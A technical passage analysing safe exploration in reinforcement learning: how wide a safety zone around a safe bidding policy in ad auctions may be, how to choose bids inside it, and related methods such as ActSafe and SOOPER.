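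Limiting the network's slope does not make the true Q function smooth. Suppose the true Q value is 26 for bids up to 1.1 and 20 for anything higher. A network with a slope limit of 3 has to spread this fall of 6 over at least 2 units of bid. If it centres the fall on 1.1, its estimate at a bid of 1.15 is 22.85 instead of 20. An engineer who used the network's limit as $L_Q$ would conclude that moving from 1.05 to 1.15 can lower Q by at most 0.3, when it actually lowers Q by 6. The constraint hides a steep fall that an unconstrained network with enough data might have shown.

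Ahmed and Begum justify the limit by claiming that small movements of the arm change the three scores only slightly. This is plausible while the arm approaches an object, but less so at contact, when a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the grip holds. They report that their simulation predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality, and they describe their guarantee as empirical, not formal.

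A slope limit on the network does lead to a limit on the true Q function if one also knows how wrong the network can be. If the estimate $\hat{Q}$ has a Lipschitz constant $\hat{L}$ and is never more than $e$ away from the truth, then

$$|Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2)| \le \hat{L}\,|a_1-a_2| + 2e.$$

In the example, the largest error $e$ is 3, so the limit for a move of 0.1 is 0.3 + 6 = 6.3, which covers the real loss. Almost all of this limit comes from the error term. Finding $e$ requires knowing the true Q function at bids that nobody has tried, and spectral normalization cannot provide that information.

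## How wide the safety zone may be

The constant $L_Q$ limits how much a single unusual bid can reduce the expected return. An exploration policy makes many such bids in a day, and each one changes the budget left for the next. The width of the safety zone must therefore be based on a bound on the total reduction, which Mou and colleagues provide in their Theorem 3.

The exploration window consists of $\Delta T$ consecutive steps, from $t_1$ to $t_2$. The zone runs from $\mu_s(s)-\xi$ to $\mu_s(s)+\xi$, where ξ is its half-width. Mou and colleagues count the steps from 0, so in a day of 96 steps a window with $t_1 = 0$ starts at midnight and one with $t_1 = 48$ starts at noon.

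### Replacing one bid at a time

The proof replaces the exploration policy with the safe policy one step at a time and adds up the resulting changes in value. Suppose the window covers steps 10, 11 and 12. Policy A is the exploration policy, policy D is the safe policy, and policies B and C are mixtures of the two.

| Policy | Step 10 | Step 11 | Step 12 | All other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | explore | explore | explore | safe |
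| B | explore | explore | safe | safe |
| C | explore | safe | safe | safe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe |

A and B behave identically until the end of step 11, so they reach step 12 in the same states with the same probabilities. In step 12, A makes an exploratory bid $a_{12}$ and then follows the safe policy for the rest of the day. Its expected reward from that point on is, by definition, $Q^{\mu_s}(s_{12}, a_{12})$. B makes the safe bid instead, so its expected reward is $Q^{\mu_s}(s_{12}, \mu_s(s_{12}))$. Discounting from step 12 back to the start of the day gives

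$$V(A)-V(B)=\gamma^{12}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\mu_s}(s_{12},a_{12})-Q^{\mu_s}(s_{12},\mu_s(s_{12}))\right].$$

The same reasoning applies to B and C, which differ only in step 11, and to C and D, which differ only in step 10. When we add the three differences, $V(B)$ and $V(C)$ cancel, leaving $V(A)-V(D)$. For a window of any length, the result is

$$V(\pi_e)-V(\mu_s)=\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\mu_s}(s_t,a_t)-Q^{\mu_s}(s_t,\mu_s(s_t))\right].$$

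This equation is exact. For example, suppose the exploratory bids change the Q value by an average of −0.6, −0.4 and +0.3 in steps 10, 11 and 12. With γ = 0.99, the discount factors for these steps are 0.904, 0.895 and 0.886, so exploration lowers the value of the day by 0.63.

We have to replace the exploratory bids from last to first, so that only safe bids follow each bid we replace. If we replaced the bid in step 10 first, the two policies would differ in step 10 and then both explore in steps 11 and 12. Comparing them would require the Q function of a policy that explores, and $L_Q$ may not apply to that function.

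An early exploratory bid can leave the advertiser with an unusual budget in which later bids do more harm. The equation accounts for this. The Q value of the bid in step 10 includes its consequences for the rest of the day under the safe policy, and the term for step 12 averages over the states that exploration reaches, including those with an unusual budget. $L_Q$ therefore has to hold in those states as well as in the ones the safe policy normally visits. If it does, the limit on the total loss grows only in proportion to the number of exploratory bids.

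The equation is a special case of the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The lemma gives the difference in expected return between any two policies. In each state the first policy visits, the two policies' actions are compared using the second policy's Q function, and the differences in value are discounted and summed. Kakade and Langford used the lemma to work out how far a policy could move towards a new one in a single update and still be sure to improve. In the bidding case, the terms outside the window are zero because both policies make the same bid there. Mou and colleagues prove this case from scratch, without citing the lemma.

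### From the total loss to the width

No exploratory bid is more than ξ away from the safe bid, so each difference in the sum is at most $L_Q\,\xi$ in size. Therefore

$$|V(\pi_e)-V(\mu_s)|\;\le\; L_Q\,\xi\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2}\gamma^{t}\;\le\; L_Q\,\xi\,\gamma^{t_1}\,\Delta T.$$

The second inequality replaces every discount factor in the window with the largest one, $\gamma^{t_1}$. To keep the loss within the allowance $\varepsilon_s$, it is enough to choose

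$$\xi\le\frac{\varepsilon_s}{L_Q\,\gamma^{t_1}\,\Delta T}.$$

Keeping the exact sum allows a somewhat wider zone. If γ is below 1, the limit becomes

$$\xi\le\frac{\varepsilon_s\,(1-\gamma)}{L_Q\,\gamma^{t_1}\,(1-\gamma^{\Delta T})}.$$

The two formulas give nearly the same width for short windows, but they can differ considerably over a whole day. With γ = 0.99, the discount factors for 96 steps add up to only 61.9, so the exact formula allows a zone 55% wider. With γ = 0.999, as in the Taobao trial, it allows a zone 5% wider.

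Neither formula depends on how the exploration policy chooses its bids within the zone. The policy can draw them at random, follow a badly trained neural network or even pick the worst available bid every time, and the limit still holds. This guarantee depends only on the true Q function of the safe policy, and only through $L_Q$, so nobody has to learn that function before exploration starts.

A learned Q function would be a poor substitute in this calculation because its errors add up over the window. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.1, the difference between two estimates can be wrong by 0.2. Over a day with γ = 0.99, this adds 0.2 × 61.9 = 12.4 to the possible loss. The whole allowance in the simulated auction is 10.6, so the calculated possible loss would exceed it even for a zone of zero width.

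The guarantee depends on how the system uses the safe policy. The centre of the zone has to be the bid that the safe policy would make in the current state. If exploration has overspent, the safe policy may lower its bid, and the zone has to move with it. Replaying yesterday's bids would remove this response, and the proof would no longer apply. The system also has to return to the safe policy after the window. If it switched to a newly trained policy instead, the calculation would not cover the loss from that policy.

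The absolute value in the theorem limits the possible gain as well as the possible loss, so with an allowance of 5%, the exploration policy can do at most 5% better or worse than the safe policy. This limit does not apply to a policy trained on the new data, which could do more than 5% better or worse.

The constant $L_Q$ is uncertain, but a moderate error in it weakens the guarantee only moderately. If the true constant is twice the assumed one, the greatest possible loss is also twice the allowance, or 10% instead of 5%.

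The limit applies to each day separately, so an advertiser whose account explores every day for four weeks could lose 5% each day. If the account explores on only one day in five, the average loss is at most 1%. The platform could then make the zone five times as wide and still keep the average loss within 5%, but the advertiser could lose 25% on a day with exploration. The allowance should therefore be defined as either a daily limit or an average over several days.

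### A worked example

The safe policy in Mou and colleagues' simulated auction collected a total reward of 212.36, so an allowance of 5% is 10.618. The table uses this allowance with γ = 0.99 and the $L_Q$ of 2.99 from the invented example in the previous section. The last column uses the same allowance and $L_Q$ without discounting.

| Exploration window | ξ from the paper's formula | ξ from the exact sum | ξ if γ = 1 |
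|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 steps | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| First 4 steps of the day | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 4 steps from noon ($t_1 = 48$) | 1.44 | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| Last 4 steps ($t_1 = 92$) | 2.24 | 2.27 | 0.89 |

If the safe policy bids 1.2, exploring all day allows bids between about 1.16 and 1.24, or between 1.14 and 1.26 with the exact sum. Exploring for a single hour allows a far wider zone. From noon, the zone would extend below zero, so the system would have to cut it off at the lowest permitted bid. The guarantee would still hold, because the remaining bids are within ξ of the safe one.

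A highest price of 1,000 yuan gives an $L_Q$ of 101. With this value, the exact sum would limit the half-width to 0.0017 for a whole day, which is too narrow for the agent to learn much.

For exploration that lasts all day, the exact formula has a simpler form. The value of the safe policy equals its average reward per step, $\bar r$, multiplied by the sum of the discount factors, provided the average uses the same discounting. That sum also appears in the denominator of the width formula, so it cancels. With an allowance of 5%, the result is

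$$\xi\le 0.05\,\frac{\bar r}{L_Q}.$$

Measuring changes in the Q value as a percentage of an average step's reward makes it easy to judge a width without knowing the length of the day. If changing the bid by 1% can change the Q value by at most 1% of an average step's reward, the zone may extend 5% to either side of the safe bid. If the same change in the bid can change the Q value by up to 4%, the zone may extend only 1.25% to either side.

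### Why a later start seems to allow more

In the table, moving the four exploratory steps from midnight to noon raises the half-width from 0.89 to 1.44. Mou and colleagues note after their proof that the later exploration starts, the smaller the difference in value. The formula uses the same $L_Q$ at midnight and at noon, so it does not account for how much of the day remains for exploration to damage, which most readers would probably assume is why later exploration is safer.

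The difference comes entirely from discounting. With γ = 0.99, a loss at noon counts for 62% as much as the same loss at midnight, so the formula allows bids that could do 1.62 times as much damage. Four bids at the edge of the noon zone could reduce rewards by up to 17.2 as measured at noon, which counts as 10.6 in $V$. With γ = 1, the starting time does not matter, as the last column shows. With γ = 0.999, as in the Taobao trial, starting at noon widens the zone by only 5%.

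A platform whose advertisers value evening sales as much as morning ones should leave out the factor $\gamma^{t_1}$ and replace the discounted sum with the number of steps. The width then does not depend on the time of day, so the platform can explore wherever it most needs data.

Starting late in the day can also genuinely reduce the risk, because a bid in the last step has no later rewards to affect, so the Q function is just the immediate reward. In the invented example, its Lipschitz constant is then 2 instead of 2.99, which allows a zone about 50% wider for that step. To justify a wider zone earlier in the evening, an engineer would have to show that the remaining budget matters less as the day goes on. This is not always true, because some advertisers may have their best opportunities in the evening.

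### The widths used in the experiments

Mou and colleagues used a half-width ξ of 0.5 in the simulated auction and 0.1 in the Taobao trial. They do not report $L_Q$, the constants $k_1$ to $k_4$, or when the exploration window opened and closed, so readers cannot recalculate either width from the paper. They list ξ among the learning algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, so they most likely set the widths by hand.

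If exploration in the simulated auction lasted all day, the reported safety zone, with a half-width of 0.5, would satisfy the paper's formula only if the Lipschitz constant $L_Q$ is at most 0.22. The paper does not specify whether the reward of 212.36 is a discounted total. If it is, the exact sum raises the limit on $L_Q$ to 0.34. If it is an undiscounted total and the rewards arrive evenly over the day, the exact sum also gives 0.22.

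These values are low for this auction. Even with the minimum bids spread evenly over the permitted range, as in the previous section, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are each 0.5 in the busiest steps. Since an impression can be worth up to 1, $L_Q$ is at least 1, even without any effect on the budget. The half-width given by the exact sum would then be at most 0.17 for a whole day.

The constant $L_Q$ could be lower if many impressions could not be won at any permitted bid. The window may also have been shorter than a day. A half-width of 0.5 would be acceptable for the first 23 steps if $L_Q$ were 1, and for the first seven if it were 2.99. Nobody can tell whether the simulation followed the theorem without knowing the window and $L_Q$.

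The Taobao results allow a more direct check that requires neither $L_Q$ nor the window. In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, Mou and colleagues measured a 3.32% loss for a simple exploration policy, which draws bids from a bell curve centred on the safe bid and cut off at the edges of the zone. On average, these bids are at most half as far from the safe bid as the edge is. According to the proof, the loss cannot exceed $L_Q$ times this average distance times the sum of the discount factors, so the limit for bids at the edge is at least twice as high. If the simple policy really lost 3.32%, the theorem's limit for the whole zone must therefore be at least 6.6%, which exceeds the 5% allowance.

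With a correct constant, the formula would have allowed a half-width of at most 0.075, not 0.1. This assumes that the simple policy used the reported half-width and that the measured loss is accurate. Mou and colleagues give no margin of error, and a true loss below 2.5% would remove the conflict.

The losses they measured in the trial stayed below 5%, but the theorem did not guarantee this for every way of choosing bids within the zone. The worst case could have been considerably higher than 6.6%. Mou and colleagues report that their learned Q functions are nearly quadratic, so a graph of Q against the bid is close to a parabola. If the true Q function also has this shape, the effects of the bell curve's deviations to either side cancel except for a loss that grows with the square of the distance. The average squared distance is at most a third of the squared distance at the edge, so a policy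 that always chose the worse edge would lose at least about 10%.

Mou and colleagues do not report the typical bid in the trial, so it is also hard to judge whether a half-width of 0.1 is cautious. That is 10% of a safe bid of 1 but only 1% of a safe bid of 10. A platform that adopts the method should record its typical bids, the exploration window and the assumed constant along with the width, so that someone can later check whether the width matched the allowance.

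### A narrow zone all day or a wide one for an hour

If the window opens at the start of the day, the paper's formula fixes the product of the width and the number of steps for a given allowance. In the worked example, the platform can explore for 96 steps with a half-width of 0.037 or for 4 steps with a half-width of 0.89, and the maximum possible loss is the same.

Bids in the wide zone give more information about how the Q function changes with the bid. When results are noisy, the precision of an estimated slope grows with the number of bids and with the square of their distance from the centre. The wide zone has 1/24 as many bids at 24 times the distance, so it gives 24 times as much information about the slope. Exploring it can also uncover a much better bid far from the safe one.

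Wide exploration does not necessarily reduce the loss for a given amount of this information. If the safe bid is already near the peak of the Q function, the actual loss also grows with the square of the distance. Exploring the wide zone then loses about 24 times as much as exploring the narrow one. It yields more information because it uses more of the allowance, while the loss in the narrow zone stays far below the worst case that sets its width.

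The main disadvantage of a short window is that it covers only one part of the day. A platform that explores for four steps after midnight learns little about bidding at eight in the evening, when the traffic and the remaining budget are different. A platform with many advertisers can avoid this by giving them different windows. The 10,000 advertisers in the Taobao trial, for example, could form 24 groups of more than 400, each exploring for a different hour. Together, the groups would cover the whole day with a wide zone, and each advertiser would still have the same limit on its loss. To give every group the same width, the platform should again leave out the factor $\gamma^{t_1}$.

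The proof also allows the width to change from step to step, as long as the discounted widths sum to at most $\varepsilon_s/L_Q$. A platform can therefore use a narrow zone for most of the day and a wider one during the hours it knows least about.

### Actions with several dimensions

The bid in the auction is a single number, but in many systems an action consists of several numbers. An advertiser might use separate multipliers for four product categories, and the controller of a chemical plant might set a temperature and a flow rate. The step-by-step replacement works the same way for these actions, but the meaning of distance changes, and so does the shape of the zone.

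Suppose $L_Q$ limits the change in the Q function per unit of straight-line distance. The zone is then a ball of radius ξ around the safe action. If each of four multipliers moves by 0.1, the action moves by 0.2, because the distance is the square root of four times 0.01. For each multiplier to vary freely within its own interval, the half-width of each interval has to be ξ/2, or $\xi/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions.

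Straight-line distance makes little sense when the numbers have different units, such as degrees and litres per minute. An engineer can instead find a separate constant $L_i$ for each component of the action and choose half-widths $\xi_i$ that satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}L_i\,\xi_i\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_s}{\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2}\gamma^{t}}.$$

All components now share one allowance. With four multipliers that each have a constant of 2.99, the all-day half-width from the worked example falls from 0.057 to 0.014 per multiplier. The platform could also vary one multiplier at a time with the full half-width of 0.057. This would show the effect of each multiplier separately, but not how they interact. For instance, a higher bid in one category may help only if the advertiser bids less in another.

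Exploration within a ball of fixed radius becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. In 100 dimensions, a random move of length ξ typically changes each component by only about ξ/10. If only one component offers an improvement, most of the move is in directions that do not help, but the bound on the loss still depends on the move's full length. The method therefore works best for systems with few adjustable numbers, or those where an engineer already knows which few are worth varying.

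## Choosing actions inside the zone: performance against information

The limit on lost value holds however the system chooses bids inside the safety zone, so it can choose them either to earn as much as possible while exploring or to collect the data that will most improve the next policy. These aims can conflict, because a bid with a high learned Q value will probably earn more today, but a bid with an uncertain result may provide more useful data.

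### A bell curve around the safe bid

The simplest rule, used in the Taobao trial, samples bids from a truncated Gaussian with the safe bid as its mean and a standard deviation of σ. It needs no Q function, so it works even before any training. Mou and colleagues object that its bids are too similar to the safe policy's to give the learner much new feedback.

That is true if σ is small compared with the half-width ξ. With σ at a third of ξ, about two thirds of the bids fall in the middle third of the zone, and their records mostly repeat what the safe policy's records already contain. The curve is also symmetric, so half of the bids go in the direction that existing evidence suggests is worse.

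The settings in the experiments were different, however. The last two rows of the table concern the alternative rule described below.

| Setting | Simulated auction | Taobao trial |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ | 1 | 0.15 |
| Half-width ξ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Density at the zone's edge, relative to the centre | 88% | 80% |
| λ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Candidate bids per choice | 1,000 | 50 |

The density at the edge of the zone, relative to the centre, is $e^{-\xi^2/2\sigma^2}$. When this ratio is 88% or 80%, the truncated Gaussian is nearly flat, so a bid at the edge is almost as likely as the safe bid. In the simulation, the root-mean-square distance from the safe bid is 0.284, compared with 0.289 for bids drawn uniformly across the zone. The data resembled the safe policy's because the zone was narrow, and a different rule for choosing bids within the same zone could not change that resemblance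 much.

### Tilting the curve towards promising bids

Mou and colleagues propose moving the distribution towards bids that the learned Q function $\hat{Q}$ rates highly, while limiting how far it departs from the Gaussian. They measure the departure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new distribution π and the Gaussian $\pi_N$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_N)=\int \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_N(a)}\,da.$$

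The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and large if $\pi$ often chooses bids that $\pi_N$ would rarely choose. For example, shifting a bell curve by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5. The task is to find the distribution with the highest average $\hat{Q}$ among those whose divergence does not exceed a limit $\varepsilon_e$.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a price λ for each unit of divergence, and to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{Q}]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_N)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the Gaussian multiplied by $e^{\hat{Q}/\lambda}$ and divided by a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

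$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{Q}]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_N)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. Written out, the tilted rule is

$$\pi_e(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{-\frac{(a-\mu_s(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\hat{Q}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right\}.$$

Cutting this curve off at the edges gives the best distribution among those confined to the zone, for the same λ.

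Mou and colleagues derive the same formula by leaving out the condition that probabilities add up to 1 and rescaling at the end. This omission affects their argument against the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N,\pi)$, which they reject because it could produce negative probabilities. With the condition included, the reversed divergence gives $\lambda\pi_N/(c-\hat{Q})$ for some constant $c$ above every value of $\hat{Q}$. This expression is always positive, so the reversed divergence also works, although the one they chose is convenient.

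The standard deviation σ controls how widely the bids would spread if $\hat{Q}$ were flat. The parameter λ controls how strongly differences in $\hat{Q}$ affect the choice, with smaller values giving them more influence. Raising $\hat{Q}$ by λ multiplies a bid's weight by about 2.7, and raising it by 3λ multiplies it by about 20. A very large λ leaves the Gaussian almost unchanged, while a very small one makes the system pick the highest-rated bid in the zone nearly every time.

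A suitable λ depends on the scale of the learned Q function, since only the ratio $\hat{Q}/\lambda$ matters. Retraining can change that scale, and the published algorithm allows a new λ in each round. Its users set λ by hand and never fix $\varepsilon_e$, so the divergence varies from state to state. The bids move much further from the Gaussian where $\hat{Q}$ is steep than where it is flat.

Mou and colleagues label the Gaussian term in the exponent "safety" and the Q term "efficiency". With their settings, the Gaussian term offers little protection. An advantage of only 0.0125 in $\hat{Q}$ cancels the whole penalty for bidding at the edge in the simulation, and an advantage of 0.067 cancels it in the Taobao trial. The cut-off at distance ξ keeps a misleading $\hat{Q}$ from doing more damage.

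### Drawing a bid in practice

A neural network supplies $\hat{Q}$, so there is no ready-made formula for sampling from the tilted curve. The system draws candidates evenly across the zone, calculates each one's weight from the expression above, and picks one with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels, so the system doesn't need to calculate it.

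In the Taobao trial, 50 candidates in a zone 0.2 wide lay about 0.004 apart on average, which is close enough together for a smooth Q function. The same number would be sparse for several bids at once. With four separate multipliers, it would give about the same resolution as a grid with fewer than three values per multiplier.

Computing the weights directly can cause numerical overflow. If $\hat{Q}$ is around 200 and λ is 0.1, the exponent is around 2,000, and the result is too large for a standard floating-point number. Subtracting the largest exponent from all of them before exponentiating avoids this without changing the probabilities.

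An example shows what the tilt does. Suppose $\hat{Q}=-0.05(a-a^*)^2$, where the highest-rated bid $a^*$ lies 2 above the safe bid, and let σ = 1 and λ = 0.1 as in the simulation. If $x$ is the distance above the safe bid, the exponent is

$$-\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{(x-2)^2}{2}=-(x-1)^2-1.$$

This describes another bell curve, with a mean 1 above the safe bid and a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. A zone of ±0.5 around the safe bid excludes the peak and leaves only part of the rising side, so bids near the upper edge are the most likely.

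| Distance from the safe bid | Cut-off Gaussian | Tilted rule |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.3 | 19% | 7% |
| −0.3 to −0.1 | 20% | 12% |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 21% | 19% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 19% | 35% |

The average bid moves by only 0.15 once the zone cuts off the curve. With λ = 0.01, 96% of the bids would fall in the top fifth of the zone.

If $\hat{Q}$ is correct, the tilted rule gains 0.025 per exploratory bid compared with the safe bid. If the true peak lies 2 below the safe bid, the rule loses 0.034. The cut-off Gaussian loses 0.004 in both cases. The tilted rule's performance therefore depends more on the accuracy of the learned Q function, although always bidding at the wrong edge would lose even more, at 0.11 per bid.

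### What the 2022 tests measured

Mou and colleagues tested how much a poor Q function could hurt performance. In the simulated auction, they ran the tilted rule with seven Q functions learned from bidding policies of different quality, using σ = 1 and λ = 0.1. Exploration collected more value when the bidding policy was better. The worst result was 3.52% below the safe policy, within the allowed 5%.

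The worst of the seven Q functions was mediocre. Its policy earned 3.39 yuan of revenue per yuan spent, compared with 3.64 for the safe policy and 3.82 for the best of the seven. A Q function that ranked the bids in reverse order would be a harder test. The result shows that the rule tolerated ordinary training failures in one simulated market.

They also varied σ and λ for the worst and the best of these Q functions. With the worst, exploration lost less when λ was large and σ small, which keeps the bids near the safe policy's. With the best, a small λ was better, and σ could be larger. All the losses stayed within 5%. An engineer has to choose λ before knowing how good $\hat{Q}$ is, and simulator scores are a poor guide to that. A cautious approach is to begin with a large λ and reduce it only after live results support the learned Q function.

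The live test with 1,300 advertisers compared both rules with the safe policy.

| Rule | Value won | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off Gaussian | −3.32% | +1.11% |
| Tilted rule | −1.83% | +0.67% |

Advertisers under both rules spent slightly more and won less value. Cost per unit of value rose by about 4.6% with the Gaussian and 2.5% with the tilted rule. The tilted rule did better on both measures, but the gap in value won is only 1.49 percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error. Elsewhere in the paper, ten live comparisons repeated another experiment with different random seeds, and their results ranged from −0.53% to +3.01%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the trained policies, but it suggests chance could explain a good part of the gap.

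Even if the gap is real, the learned Q function may have directed exploration towards better bids, or it may have peaked near the safe bid and kept exploration closer to it. If the true Q function is a parabola that peaks at the safe bid, bids about 26% closer to it would reduce a loss of 3.32% to 1.83%, but they would also provide less information. A record of how far the bids were from the safe bid would help to distinguish the two explanations.

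### Whether better earnings mean better data

Mou and colleagues define an efficient exploration policy as one whose data give the learner new feedback. But they call the tilted rule "more efficient" than the Gaussian because it collected more value in every round of their simulation. That is a measure of performance, and it doesn't show that the tilted rule gave the learner more new feedback, since the safe policy also collects plenty of value while supplying almost no new information.

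The most direct way to compare the information each rule gathers is to collect equal amounts of data with each, train a new policy on each set with the same algorithm, and compare the policies in live auctions. Mou and colleagues report gains from retrained policies, but no comparison between policies trained on tilted data and policies trained on Gaussian data. Chance in training and in the auctions can hide the difference, so each rule needs several repetitions, which makes the test expensive.

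Coverage is easier to measure. An engineer can divide the zone into intervals and count the bids in each, separately for different times of day and budgets. In the example above, the tilted rule places 7% of its bids in the least-visited fifth of the zone, while the Gaussian places 19% there. Coverage shows where data are missing, but it gives equal weight to bids in well-understood and poorly understood situations.

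A third approach estimates how much uncertainty the data remove. If the result of the safe bid is already known, the average squared distance from that bid measures this for an estimated slope. In the example, the average is 0.081 for the Gaussian and 0.088 for the tilted rule, which is 9% higher. Alternating between the two edges of the zone gives 0.25, about three times either value. If the Q function is a parabola, alternating also loses about three times as much performance as the Gaussian, but it needs no neural network.

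A better reason for the tilt than this small gain in precision is that it tests the overestimates that would mislead training. If $\hat{Q}$ rates a bid near the upper edge too highly, the tilted rule tries it often, and the resulting records correct the mistake. Underestimates are more persistent because the rule rarely tries a good bid with a low rating, and with a small λ it may never try it, leaving the rating uncorrected.

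Both rules also reveal little about what happens at budgets the safe policy doesn't reach. They draw each bid separately, so high and low bids largely cancel over the day. With the live settings of the Gaussian, single bids deviate from the safe bid by up to 0.1, but the average deviation over 96 steps is typically about 0.006. The advertiser therefore reaches the evening with nearly the same budget as under the safe policy. Bidding 0.05 above the safe bid all day would stay inside the zone but lead to different budgets, so the advertiser could learn what happens at them.

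### ActSafe: looking for uncertainty among safe policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that explicitly seeks information. ActSafe learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it measures how uncertain each prediction is. The relevant uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. More records would not reduce the uncertainty due to luck in a single auction.

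Safety in this setting concerns a cost separate from the reward, for example 1 for each collision of a robot. The expected total cost of an episode must stay below a limit $d$. ActSafe treats a policy as safe if its expected cost stays below $d$ under every model consistent with the data so far. For a fixed number of episodes, it first ignores the reward and runs the safe policy expected to pass through the most uncertain states and actions. It then looks for high rewards, with the same limit on cost.

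ActSafe ignores the reward at first so that it can expand the set of policies it judges safe. The best policy may be safe but initially fall outside this set because the model is uncertain about it. Reducing the uncertainty around policies already in the set lets ActSafe certify neighbouring ones, and repeating this can expand the set until it includes the best policy. A safety zone with a fixed centre never expands in this way.

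The theory behind ActSafe also uses Lipschitz constants. A policy may join the safe set if the cost of a nearby certified policy, plus a bound on the difference between their costs, stays below $d$. This bound is extremely cautious. With 96 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 for the cost and the dynamics, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, changing every action by 0.001 gives a bound of 92, when the total cost can be at most 96. The practical version of ActSafe skips this comparison and checks each policy's cost directly under the plausible models.

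The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, and all policies are continuous.
- The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere.
- At least one safe policy is known at the start.
- The dynamics belong to a class of functions with limited roughness, with a known bound. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every input, then produces reliable error margins.

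Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode satisfies the cost limit and the final policy is close to the best one reachable. Their bound on the number of episodes is finite but grows with the sixth power of the episode length. For 96 steps, that factor alone is about 780 billion, so the bound is too large to use for planning an experiment.

In experiments on two standard control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that ignored the uncertainty when judging safety did incur safety costs, but it also reached a higher reward.

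As and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks on simulated robots that navigate from camera images. It violated the limits much less than earlier methods but earned slightly lower rewards than the best of them. Before these tests, the system had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of all the data, during which unsafe behaviour did not count. A system without a safe place to practise would need another source for that early data.

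In a version of the cart task with rare rewards, a learner that explored with random actions ended up with a worse policy than ActSafe, even though the random learner was free to act unsafely. Reaching informative states in that task takes a coordinated series of actions, which random choices seldom produce. Reaching unusual budgets in an auction may also take coordinated actions.

ActSafe would need changes to protect an advertiser. Under its definition of safety, a policy that wins nothing all day is safe if it incurs no cost. The advertiser's safety requirement concerns the reward itself, so the platform would have to turn lost value into a cost or keep exploration inside a zone that limits the loss.

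### Methods from 2026

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticises this neglect of reward because a phase of pure exploration allows arbitrarily poor performance until it ends. Their method, SOOPER, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward and maximises the sum from the beginning. It starts with a safe policy and returns to it whenever a cautious estimate of the total cost reaches the limit.

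Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero as the number of episodes grows. This guarantee covers performance during learning, not just at the end. In five runs on a remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy and satisfied the safety limit throughout. The size of the bonus needs careful tuning in practice, because too large a bonus causes needless exploration and too small a bonus ends exploration early.

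*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that a policy must be expected to encounter. The method chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies that meet this minimum. If the safe policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it, the requirement doesn't reduce predicted reward. On the pendulum task, the method found a good policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

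Vignola and colleagues also define the most information that $N$ observations can provide, which appears in their guarantee. For a particular set of observations, the information gained is

$$\tfrac12\ln\det\left(I+\nu^{-2}K\right),$$

where $\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the matrix $K$ records how similar the observations are according to the Gaussian process. Suppose the noise and the initial uncertainty both have a variance of 1. One observation provides 0.35 units of information. Repeating it raises the total to 0.55, while an unrelated second observation raises it to 0.69. The formula thus captures why another thousand safe bids in a familiar state are worth so little.

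*SHAPO* (2026) estimates uncertainty from how sharply a policy's predicted results change when its parameters change slightly, and steers training away from sensitive policies. ActSafe instead directs exploration toward uncertainty. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats improving the model and enlarging the safe region as one task, and proves that its procedure advances both until neither can improve further.

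An engineer could add these ideas to the tilted rule without affecting the limit on lost value. One would train several Q functions on the same records from different starting weights, and use the standard deviation of their predictions, $u(s,a)$, as a rough measure of uncertainty. The weights would then be

$$\exp\left\{-\frac{(a-\mu_s(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\hat{Q}(s,a)+b\,u(s,a)}{\lambda}\right\},$$

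where $b$ sets the value of information. Suppose one bid has an estimated Q value of 26.0 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another, equally far from the safe bid, has 25.9 with 0.25. With λ = 0.1 and no bonus, the system picks the first 2.7 times as often as the second. With $b = 1$, the ratio is reversed.

The networks can all make the same mistake and agree on a wrong value, so some bids should still come from the plain Gaussian. Instead of adding a bonus for uncertainty, an engineer could consider only bids whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and weight those by $\hat{Q}$. If no bid in the zone exceeds the threshold in a given state, the system can return to the safe bid and save the allowance for states where uncertainty is higher.

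## Training on data from inside the zone and repeating the cycle

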